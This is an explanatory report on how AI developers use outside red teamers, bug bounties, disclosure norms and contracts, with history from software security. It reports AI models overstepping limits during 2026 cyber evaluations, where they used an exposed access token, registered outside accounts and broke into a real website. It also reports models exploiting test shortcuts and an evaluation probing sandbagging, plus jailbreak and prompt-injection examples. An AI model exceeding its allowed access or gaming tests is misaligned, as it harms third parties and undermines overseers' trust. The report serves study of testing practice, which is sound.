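# How AI developers handle outside red teaming and flaw reports: conflicts of interest, disclosure norms and contractual limits on research

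## How software flaws are reported, and who tests AI systems

AI developers, the companies that make and offer AI systems, test those systems themselves and also rely on outsiders. Much of the outside work is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. An outsider who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell, how long to wait for a fix and how much to publish. The developer often picks the tester, pays for the work, controls access to the system and writes the contract that every user accepts. Most disputes about outside testing concern these powers and whether their use biases the findings or keeps them from the public.

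The same disputes arose in software security from the late 1980s on. They led to a practice called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw first tells the product's maker (in software, the vendor) and publishes later, on an agreed or announced timetable. Proposals for AI borrow heavily from this practice.

### One bug, from report to publication

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has handled vulnerability reports for decades. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. In late 2025, a bug in React, a widely used code library for building websites, went from report to publication in four days.

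Part of React runs on the website's server. When a visitor's browser sends a request, React unpacks it and turns it into a function call. Lachlan Davidson discovered that an attacker could, without logging in, send a request that made the server run the attacker's code during the unpacking. The bug scored 10.0, the highest score on the standard severity scale.

According to the React team's public notice (React, 2025), Davidson reported the bug on 29 November through Meta's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports within a stated scope. Security staff at Meta, where React began, confirmed the bug the next day, a Sunday (React, 2025). That is quick by current standards. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) recommends that suppliers respond within a set time, such as two to three business days. The US Cybersecurity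 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued this guidance with the US National Security Agency and partner bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

An embargo followed, during which the people who knew about the flaw kept it from the public. The React team had a fix by 1 December and spent the next two days testing it with hosting companies and open-source projects, some of which put temporary protections in place. CISA and its partners warn that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak, and that a long one does not necessarily reduce danger, since attackers may find the same flaw on their own.

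On 3 December the team released the fix and announced the bug under the identifier CVE-2025-55182. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public numbering scheme that lets vendors, customers and scanning tools refer to the same flaw. Next.js, a popular framework, includes its own copy of React, so many tools did not recognise Next.js sites as vulnerable. Its maker published a second CVE number so that tools would detect them, but the registry later rejected that number as a duplicate. *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025) called the rejection technically correct.

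The React notice described the effect of the bug and the versions to install, but withheld further details until the fix had spread. Davidson also held back his method to give people time to patch. Someone else's working exploit began circulating about 30 hours after the announcement, and Davidson released his own several hours later. False exploits had also spread by then, and he worried that site owners who tested their sites with them would wrongly conclude they were safe.

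The last phase, deployment, depended on each site owner installing the update, which nobody involved up to that point could control. The US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, as the public database GCVE reproduces it, lists 12 December as the due date for action and records that the bug was used in ransomware campaigns. Even with a fast and cooperative disclosure, there was a period when attackers had the method and many owners might not yet have installed the fix. The case was favourable in one respect, because the React team could write a patch that removed the fault.

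### How the norms arose

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a security flaw told the vendor privately and took no further action. In November 1988 a self-replicating program, the Morris worm, spread through research and defence computers. According to Communications of the ACM, the response team that became CERT/CC was founded on 14 November as a result of the worm. DARPA (1988), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced the team a month later and assigned it to help identify and repair vulnerabilities, reasoning that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house.

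The new centre checked reports, alerted vendors and published once a fix was available. Schneier (2001) argued in *Full Disclosure* that vendors lost nothing by waiting, because nobody would publish until they had a fix, so many holes stayed open for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public.

Frustration with this arrangement produced the full disclosure movement. Its main forum was Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993 and carried detailed, open discussion of vulnerabilities. Not all of its readers were hostile to CERT. In *Re: Pro Disclosure*, posted to the list, Vixie (1994) argued that CERT had done a good service if it could reach vendors before everybody knew about a bug. But in his account of the usual sequence, attackers were already using the hole when CERT heard of it and some vendors ignored the warning, which gave the critics some support.

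Rauch (1999), in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, argued for openness from the same two observations, that the honest finder of a flaw is often not the first and that exploits tend to surface between the report and the patch. He added that public discussion had a longer-term benefit, because it taught ordinary programmers to avoid buffer overruns, in which a program writes more data than the space set aside for it can hold. The subject had previously been obscure, and he reported that new exploits of this kind had fallen from about ten a week to very few. He also pointed out that full disclosure did not rule out telling the vendor first, which Bugtraq encouraged its posters to do.

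CERT/CC moved closer to the critics' position in October 2000. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, told Bugtraq's readers that the centre would publish reports after 45 days by default, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for circumstances such as active exploitation. A vendor that delayed a patch now risked having the flaw published before it was fixed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the same default today.

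A year later the dispute resumed over how much to publish. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, argued in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) that researchers were giving attackers instructions. Five recent worms had all exploited holes for which step-by-step instructions were public, and some had copied the published code down to the file names. Culp wrote that an administrator does not need to know how a hole works to install a patch. He wanted researchers to work with the vendor and then announce which products were affected, how badly, and what users should do, without ever explaining how to exploit the flaw.

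Schneier replied that vendors called a problem theoretical when researchers published only vague warnings, and that demonstration code was the only way to check that a patch worked. He agreed with Culp that vendors should get a few weeks' notice and that handing out easy-to-use attack tools was irresponsible. They still disagreed about publishing technical details and demonstration code.

Culp's worm evidence is sound but limited. Copied code is hard to explain by coincidence, but he also reported that patches had been available for up to a year before some of the worms struck, and few people had installed them. This is a problem for both men's arguments, because neither pressuring vendors nor keeping a method secret only until the patch is out protects users who ignore patches. Nobody in the argument had a count of attacks with and without disclosure, and Rauch admitted that the comparison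 was hard to make. The participants also all had conflicts of interest. Culp worked for a vendor, Rauch had co-founded the company that ran Bugtraq, and Schneier was the technology chief of a security firm. Schneier complained of researchers who published flaws to promote their own products, though he added that a selfish motive does not make the information bad.

The lasting compromise was to notify the vendor first and publish later, a practice vendors at first promoted as "responsible disclosure". In a later essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Schneier called it a good idea that works only as long as the finder can credibly threaten to publish everything. If he is right, coordinated disclosure depends on finders being free to publish everything, even though they mostly don't. A contract that removes that freedom would then also remove the vendor's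 reason to act quickly.

Vendors also began to encourage reports by offering rewards. Duo's *Lawyers Bugs and Money When Bug Bounties Went Boom* traces the idea to 1983, when the software company Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its operating system. Few companies followed. In October 1995 the browser company Netscape announced prizes for the first person to report each bug in a test version of its Navigator 2.0, with the prize depending on the bug's importance, according to the news report *Netscape Offers Rewards To "Bug Catchers"* (1995). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, started its own programme in 2004, and by Duo's account the practice grew rapidly after that.

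Payment did not remove the legal danger, because anti-hacking and copyright laws can apply to people who test a system without permission. Safe-harbour statements address part of that danger by promising that a company will not sue, report or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. *Protecting Security Researchers* (Evans, 2018) describes the statement that the file-storage company Dropbox adopted after what Evans called decades of threats and bullying. Dropbox declared that it would treat research within its policy as authorised under the main US anti-hacking law, promised not to sue even over accidental violations made in good faith, and asked for reasonable time to fix a flaw. It claimed no veto over publication, and Evans wrote that it would be wrong to use bounty payments to muzzle researchers.

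Much of this is now official advice. CISA and its partners offer sample safe-harbour wording and tell suppliers to avoid both blanket non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes, in which a supplier repairs a flaw without disclosing it. Users are far less likely to install a fix when they do not know what it is for. However, a safe harbour binds only the company that gives it. If someone else takes legal action against a researcher, the sample wording commits the supplier only to making it known that it authorised the research.

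The bounty platform HackerOne has extended safe harbour to AI in a separate statement that covers probing model behaviour and safety bypasses. New programmes on the platform get the standard safe harbour by default, but the AI version applies only if the company running the programme switches it on.

### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

HackerOne needed a second statement partly because much of what goes wrong with an AI system is not a security bug in the usual sense. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common AI reporting form, uses "flaw" as the broadest term, defined as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not involve an attacker or have hurt anyone yet.

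They define "hazard" and "vulnerability" in identical words, as conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers use the first term and security specialists the second. An incident is an event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. CISA and its partners define a vulnerability more narrowly, as a weakness that can be exploited. Their definition is more useful here because it takes the attacker into account.

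An imaginary assistant that answers personal questions and manages its user's email can illustrate all four.

- **Flaw:** the assistant gives bad advice to people who describe a mental-health crisis, contrary to its developer's stated policy.
- **Vulnerability:** a stranger can hide text in an email that causes the assistant to forward the user's private messages.
- **Hazard:** the assistant can send mail without asking the user to confirm, so any error in its output may reach other people at once.
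- **Incident:** a user follows the bad advice and comes to harm.

Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, list bad mental-health advice and non-consensual intimate imagery among the harms that AI systems already cause. A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, is an input that makes a model produce output its safeguards should block. Because someone can use it deliberately, it is a vulnerability as well as a flaw.

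The labels matter because many AI bounty programmes accept only security vulnerabilities, so they would not take a report about the bad advice.

### Four routes to testing an AI system

Longpre and Appel sort evaluations by how close the tester is to the developer. First-party testing happens in-house, second-party testers work under a contract with the developer, and third-party researchers have no such contract. They stress that the boundaries are grey. Bounty hunters fall in a grey area because nobody hires them in advance, but they follow the developer's rules and the developer pays them if it accepts their findings. The table lists them as a separate route and shows the clear-cut case of each route.

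| Route | Who pays | Who grants access | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | The developer, as employer | The developer | The developer |
| Commissioned testers | Usually the developer, under a contract | The developer, sometimes before release | Whoever the contract names |
| Bounty hunters | The developer, for each accepted report | The developer, through the programme's rules | The finder, within the programme's rules |
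| Independent researchers | An employer, a funder or the researchers themselves | The developer, through public access and its terms of use | The researcher, at the risk of a dispute over those terms |

The developer appears in every row of the access column. This is the largest practical difference from much of traditional software security, where researchers can often examine their own copy of a program. Most users reach the leading AI models through an account on the developer's service, and the developer can close that account. Even a researcher who takes no money and signs no testing contract has accepted terms of use. Longpre and Appel note that broad bans on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" in such terms can deter people from looking for flaws.

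Control over publication varies more. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, 9 allow public disclosure, including the bounty programmes of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Only 3 let the reporter stay anonymous, which matters to researchers who fear losing access or future work. What commissioned testers may disclose depends on the wording of their individual contracts.

People who accept this description still disagree about which route to rely on most. Some think developers should commission and control the testing, because they know their systems best and can give testers access that would be unsafe to give everyone. Others want legal protection for independent researchers, so that people the developer did not choose can test in good faith and publish their findings without risking a lawsuit or a closed account. A third group would give outside auditors a right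 of access that developers could not refuse, or withdraw because they disliked the findings.

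## The case for testing that developers commission and control

One argument for letting developers control outside testing is that, when a model runs only on their servers, only they can give testers an unreleased version or a released one with its safeguards switched off. Developers are also the ones who can fix what testers find. They have reasons to keep some findings private too, because a working safeguard bypass can help criminals and test records can contain trade secrets.

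### What early access makes possible

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares the versions of a model that testers might receive. Testing an early version without safeguards gives the developer an early view of the model's abilities, but this version is harder to use and may understate what the finished model can do. Once the developer has trained the model to refuse some requests, testers can try to get around those refusals while there is still time to retrain it. A later version adds filters and other protections around the model. Only the released product has all the protections used in practice, such as monitoring and action against accounts, but the public already has access to it by then.

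OpenAI's staff describe cases in which early testing led to fixes. Testers of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, got past its filter on sexual images with "visual synonyms", harmless words for things that look like what the filter blocks, and OpenAI strengthened the filter before release. Testers of GPT-4o's speech mode found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI used the testers' data to build protections and an automated check for departures from the preset voices. Because OpenAI's staff chose these examples, they don't show how often early testing leads to fixes.

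Government testers have also found flaws through early access. MLex's *OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerabilities found by US, UK safety institutes* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed vulnerabilities that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in testing before and after release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes such testing agreements as voluntary.

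Some tests need resources that most outsiders lack. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained it further to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it in biology or cyber attacks. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments. OpenAI therefore asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiments. Their feedback changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations.

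The argument for secrecy is similarly practical. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse, and that testers with early access may gain an unfair lead in research or business. How much secrecy this justifies depends on the finding. A prompt that reliably produces weapons instructions is dangerous to publish while it still works, but the danger in reporting that an assistant gives bad advice to people in a mental-health crisis is much harder to see.

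### How developers divide the work

In a 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, described three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing how the tests were designed or checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion. They can test a safety claim with their own methods or attack the safeguards as a criminal would. They can also add expertise and staff that the developer lacks.

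OpenAI sorts its outside assessments along similar lines. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to an early version of the model. For GPT-5, these teams studied deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, among other subjects. The biology and cybersecurity teams tested the model with and without safeguards. Several teams could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

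Methodology reviews, such as the one for gpt-oss, examine how OpenAI measures and interprets risk. OpenAI's remaining form of outside assessment is expert probing, in which specialists try realistic tasks from their own field and fill in structured surveys. For GPT-5, biology experts used a "helpful-only" model, which answers all requests, even harmful ones, to work through scenarios they had devised. They scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI distinguishes expert probing from red teaming, which it uses to stress-test particular safeguards and to collect data for later tests.

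The Forum wants assessors to prove that they can protect sensitive material before they receive it, and developers to share only the information necessary. It also admits that each method misses some problems. Reviewers who only read documents cannot catch errors that appear when a test runs, and few experts know both AI testing and a field such as biosecurity. The admission that most weakens the case for relying on chosen testers is that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release, when many different adversaries try the system.

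### Choosing testers and signing the contract

OpenAI set up a network of outside experts for red teaming in 2023. OpenAI (2023) invited people from fields including chemistry, law and child safety, and its criteria included relevant expertise, diverse backgrounds and no conflicts of interest. OpenAI picks members for each project, so membership does not guarantee work. It pays them for their time and told applicants that they might contribute as little as five hours in a year. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* cites the network as an example of leading AI companies' tighter control over outside research.

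OpenAI's own teams usually draw up the first list of what to test. Ahmad and colleagues explain that these teams have seen the early results and know which abilities to expect, and that outside experts can then broaden the list.

Testers also sign a non-disclosure agreement. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with assessors who test models before release. The excerpts use "Supplier" for the tester in some places and "Researcher" in another, so they may come from different kinds of contract, and any given tester may not have all the rights they describe.

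The clause on research publications lets a supplier use its work non-commercially for research, teaching and academic publication. The supplier must not reveal OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission. It must also submit the work to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing or disclosing it.

"Confidential information" includes any model that OpenAI has not released to the public by the proposed publication date, the model's outputs and any work the supplier created using it. The definition also covers individual versions and snapshots of a model. Read literally, it would keep results from a test version without safeguards confidential even after the finished model is on sale. A separate clause adds OpenAI's business and technical information, the supplier's own work product and the terms of the contract, so a supplier bound by it could not freely show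 the contract to anyone else.

The excerpt about researchers is less restrictive. Confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected while they remain secret. It does not cover information that is already public, that the researcher already had or lawfully received from someone else, or that people without access to OpenAI's material developed independently. Researchers may also disclose what a law or court order requires if they make reasonable efforts to limit the disclosure. Unlike the supplier clause, the excerpt lets them include results from a generally available version of OpenAI's technology in non-commercial research without written approval.

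OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The excerpts, however, set no deadline for its answer and do not limit its grounds for refusing. They give a supplier waiting for approval no equivalent of CERT/CC's 45-day default.

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment, free use of its models or both, though some decline. It states that no payment depends on the results. This policy removes the most direct incentive to please the developer, but a tester may still hope for another contract.

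### From the test to the system card

Early access is less useful if testers have little time to use it. TechBriefly (2025) relayed complaints from eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, who said they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months. OpenAI reportedly allowed six months for GPT-4, and testers discovered some worrying capabilities only after two months. This is a second-hand account from unnamed people, but if it is accurate, short deadlines could prevent testers from making the discoveries that early access is supposed to allow.

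Red teamers usually submit their findings in a format that OpenAI specifies. Ahmad and colleagues list the common elements as the prompts and answers, the type of problem, a severity rating and notes on how the tester chose that rating. OpenAI's staff then decide whether an example breaks an existing policy and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one or change the model's intended behaviour. They can also turn the findings into automated tests. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 produce many new test prompts from the red teamers' originals. A single finding can therefore help protect later models, but how it does so depends on the developer's choices.

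Testers who want to publish their own account then go through OpenAI's review. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, reported that this review changed neither the conclusions of its assessment of the gpt-oss work nor those of its earlier report on GPT-5. OpenAI asked for one material edit. METR had cited differences between a draft and the published paper when describing how OpenAI followed up on METR's recommendation for clearer risk threshold criteria. METR removed the reference because OpenAI considers the content of such drafts confidential.

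That is a good record on conclusions, and METR was free to tell readers about the edit. But the deleted passage was about how the developer had responded to criticism, which readers would want a methodology review to cover. Two reports by one well-known organisation also cannot show how OpenAI would treat a tester whose conclusions it strongly disliked.

Developers usually publish a summary of the findings in the system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks. OpenAI also allows some assessors to publish fuller reports after review, as METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have done.

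In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to state in their reports which claim their test supports, because different claims need different setups. A test of what a model can do at its best should use the strongest setup that a capable user would have, including the "harness", the software that gives the model tools, memory and further attempts. A comparison between models should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. A test of safeguards should use the strongest attack that the expected adversary could manage.

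These choices can change a result considerably. In UK AISI's tests on simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the tests did not find the limit of what the model could do. Tests can also overstate what a model can do. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The playbook therefore asks evaluators to report such checks, along with any refusals, faulty tasks or signs that the model had seen the answers before.

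The playbook's best evidence for privileged access comes from Apollo Research, which tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the control samples. A tester without access to the reasoning would have seen only the correct answers. OpenAI has let METR and Apollo read its models' reasoning in evaluations since GPT-5.

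OpenAI also advises evaluators on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its coding agent. This should reduce accidental underestimates of the models' capabilities, but it makes testers more dependent on the developer's help. The playbook allows reports to omit details for security or confidentiality reasons.

### Private bounties

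A private bounty lets a developer involve many more people while still choosing them and setting the rules. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported the start of one in August 2024. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly any question in a field. The target was an unreleased system of classifiers, separate models that check what users type and what the main model answers, and block harmful material.

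*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic received 800 applications for the bounty through HackerOne and invited 405 people. Anthropic estimates that 183 of them took an active part. Participants had to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic told them how the system worked and, for most of the programme, let them try once more after feedback. It estimated their total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at the required level, but Anthropic paid out $95,000 for partial answers.

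The bounty helped Anthropic find a fault that tests of the classifiers alone might have missed. One report at first appeared to describe a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens of text after a classifier had flagged the answer.

The result is weaker evidence that the safeguards could protect a real product. The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so almost nobody would have wanted to use it. Anthropic later built a version that refused far fewer harmless requests, but the bounty hunters had not attacked it. They also earned their payment once they got answers half as detailed as an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to go further.

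A week-long public demo in February 2025 did produce a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Four entries, including the one with the universal jailbreak, got through all eight, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes. The questions differed from those in the private bounty, and an automatic grader gave quick feedback, so the results don't cleanly compare open and invited testing. Still, the demo shows that invited testers' failure to find an attack is weak evidence that none exists.

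Anthropic kept the private format. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for attacks on a newer, unreleased version of the classifiers, and then moved the participants to a programme on its Claude Opus 4 model (Anthropic, 2025). In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) credit HackerOne with supporting human red teaming of a successor system, and UK AISI, CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI with testing versions of it.

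Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes the current, continuous programme, which pays up to $35,000. Participants may disclose that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to reveal the test questions, details of the safeguards or any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic, however, may keep and publish all their submissions indefinitely.

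OpenAI's biology bounties work similarly. In July 2025 OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get answers to ten questions on biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. In September OpenAI (2025) announced a round for GPT-5 with the same prizes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five. All three rounds had a non-disclosure agreement covering "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the programme continuous and raised the top reward to $50,000. Participants still have to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

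Anthropic is less restrictive about ordinary security bugs. In the policy CyberScoop quotes, it supports researchers' right to publish and asks to coordinate the timing. Weapons-related jailbreaks justify stricter rules while they still work. But the private bounties also restrict harmless information, such as how often the safeguards failed. Anthropic published such statistics from its first classifier bounty without giving away a usable attack. A participant in its current programme would need permission to do the same.

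### When outside tests reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI models went beyond the limits of two cyber evaluations run by outside testers and acted on the public internet. OpenAI (2026) described both cases on 4 August, drawing on what the testers had told it.

One evaluation, from UK AISI, required models to break into simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The institute had switched off the classifiers that block hacking and allowed internet access so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. Its instructions named the networks the models could attack but did not explain how they could use the open internet. UK AISI considers this omission a possible cause of what followed.

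UK AISI identified 19 events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. Sol used an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub that another developer's agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside network services. It also connected a server containing attack code to the public internet. The setup did not work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system contacted the server. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained the activity within about an hour. It informed OpenAI on 3 August.

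Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, gave models internet access by mistake. It had told them they were offline, and the name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address. A model broke into the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular paused the evaluations and reported no damage beyond the site's own data, although its audit was still under way.

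OpenAI responded by promising to review its approach to third-party testing within weeks. The review would cover how the company identifies high-risk tests, how it decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and its expectations for isolation, monitoring, stopping a test and reporting incidents.

The incidents support one part of the case for developer control. A model without its usual safeguards can harm people who never agreed to take part in a test, so a developer has good reason to inspect a tester's security before sharing such a model. But the incidents do not show that developers run these tests more safely than outside testers do. Earlier in July, OpenAI's own agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described growing scrutiny of OpenAI and other leading developers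 after their models escaped safeguards and test environments. OpenAI linked the outside incidents to the same general need for better security around models as they become more capable.

Better isolation and clearer instructions would reduce this danger whoever runs the test. A developer's right to approve publications would not reduce it, so the incidents don't support that part of the contracts. They also provide little evidence about researchers who test a public product with its normal safeguards in place.

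## The case for protecting independent researchers

Millions of people use popular AI systems, in many languages and for purposes the developers did not plan. No developer can hire enough testers to cover every language and purpose. Supporters of open testing therefore want to protect outsiders who look for flaws in systems already on the market. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), whose 23 authors include specialists in AI, security and law, sets out this case in detail.

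### What open testing adds

Outsiders had found a wide range of flaws in AI systems by early 2024. Researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards by making requests in languages with little digital text. Others used persuasion techniques, or removed a model's safeguards by training it further through the developer's own online service without being detected. An artist reported that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". These cases show that outsiders find real flaws in released products, though the developers may already have known about them. Several of the researchers who wrote the proposal did some of this work themselves, so they know the obstacles firsthand and would also benefit from the protection they ask for.

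Open testing also makes researchers less dependent on good relations with the developer. Some companies run programmes that give selected researchers free use or deeper access. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that contacts at OpenAI helped people get in, while applicants without connections might hear nothing back. A company can also favour researchers who share its values.

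Researchers' fear of developers seems to affect what they study. Some test text rather than images because the results are less provocative. Many wait to see what happens to the first people who try something, and some share sensitive findings only with close contacts. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that researchers may worry about hurting their chances of getting a job at the companies they test.

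Most of the research was on models from Meta and OpenAI. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 2 and test it without an account that Meta could close. OpenAI's models were popular, and the company often enforced its rules loosely. This pattern fits the claim that fear of losing access steers research, although popularity explains part of it. More direct evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and colleagues who had chosen to do this research. The authors acknowledge that this evidence leaves out people who gave up on such work, so it can't show how much research never happened.

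The case for protecting independent researchers is strongest for systems already in use, because their flaws can hurt people now. Participants in Anthropic's public demo found a universal jailbreak after its invited testers had found none, which also supports the case, though the two tests differed.

### What seven developers allowed in 2024

The 2024 proposal compared the policies of seven developers. It recorded whether each company gave researchers special access, paid for reports of security bugs and offered a safe harbour. It also recorded whether each company explained how it enforced its usage policy, gave reasons when it acted against a user and heard appeals. The table shows the results for bounties, safe harbours and appeals.

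| Developer | Security bug bounty | Safe harbour | Appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Security and, from January 2024, academic research on model safety | Yes |
| Google | Yes | None | None found |
| Meta | Yes | Certain security and privacy issues, with Meta as judge of good faith | None found |
| Anthropic | None | Security only, with Anthropic as judge of good faith | None found |
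| Cohere | None | Permission for stress tests, but no legal promise | None found |
| Inflection | None | None | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | None | Yes |

The existing safe harbours were narrow. Anthropic's might have protected a researcher who found a way into other people's accounts, but not one who got the model to produce hate speech. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether someone had acted in good faith, so a researcher could follow every rule and still lose protection. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks if the tester reported any output that broke its rules.

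Only OpenAI and Anthropic described their enforcement methods in much detail, and only Google and Inflection gave users any real explanation when they blocked a request. The survey covered written policies, which can be stricter or more lenient than a company's practice, but the authors knew of researchers who had lost accounts at four of the seven companies.

### Protection from lawsuits and closed accounts

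Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two voluntary promises. In one, the legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue, or threaten to sue, anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. The developer would treat the research as authorised under the main US anti-hacking law, waive any terms of use that forbid it, and give up claims under the copyright law that restricts bypassing technical protections. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

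Dropbox made some of the same promises to security researchers in 2018. The AI proposal goes further by covering every kind of flaw, including any output that the usage policy prohibits.

In return, researchers would agree to test only the systems the policy covers, report flaws promptly and avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. A researcher who came across someone's private data would have to stop, report it and delete all copies. Details of a flaw would stay confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, which is twice CERT/CC's default.

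The developer could not be the only judge of good faith. If it sued anyway, the researcher would have to show in court that the work had followed the rules. Protection would depend on the researcher's conduct, not their employer or qualifications. But no company can waive criminal law, and in some places it is a crime to generate certain images even as a test. The authors want governments to give guidance on such cases and, where appropriate, legal protection. They wrote the proposal for the US legal system and left other countries for later work.

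A promise not to sue does little to help a researcher whose account the developer has closed. The proposal therefore adds a technical safe harbour, under which the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. The developer could not restrict research just because the results might hurt the company, and would have to restore accounts it had penalised wrongly.

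Someone still has to distinguish researchers from attackers. One option is for universities or non-profit organisations to approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would get its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan already acts as a trusted intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. The paper suggests a trial through the National AI Research Resource, a US programme through which AI companies share resources with researchers. It warns that the arrangement would fail if developers accepted only a few partners. The other option is to let researchers appeal after a suspension, ideally to an independent reviewer.

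One detailed proposal combines advance registration with appeals. A researcher registers a plan that lists their institution, access key, timetable and the forbidden topics the work will touch. If the developer's systems later flag the account, staff check whether the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, whether the violations match the plan and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. The developer can still suspend an account that passes these checks if it has other concerns, but it must give the institution its reasons. An appeal might take 30 days.

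The developer therefore makes the first decision about an account, and an independent reviewer can examine that decision only if the developer has agreed to independent review. The sketch also favours people with institutional backing. The artist who tested Midjourney might have needed a university or non-profit to vouch for the work, and the developer could suspend anyone who had not registered. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that protection should depend on conduct rather than on who the researcher is.

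### A common system for reporting flaws

Researchers with legal protection still need to know where to send their findings. Some report to one developer when the same flaw affects several, and others do not report at all. *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal with 34 authors, tries to solve this. In their summary, Longpre and Appel list 24 organisations whose affiliates took part, including Google, Microsoft and several universities. The list also includes the bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which could gain business if developers adopted the plan.

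The proposal begins with a standard flaw report. The researcher names the system, records when the flaw appeared, explains how to reproduce it and identifies the policy it breaks. Tags help the developer decide what to fix first. If the flaw concerns a model's answers, the report should also include how often relevant prompts produce the bad output, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. One piece of bad medical advice might be a rare accident, but the same advice in a third of attempts would be a serious fault.

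The 34 authors also wrote a checklist to help testers work in good faith and report responsibly. Under their proposal, developers would publish rules of engagement and promise not to take legal action unless there was evidence that a researcher had broken them. That standard is more favourable to researchers than Meta's and Anthropic's 2024 policies, which let the company decide at its discretion.

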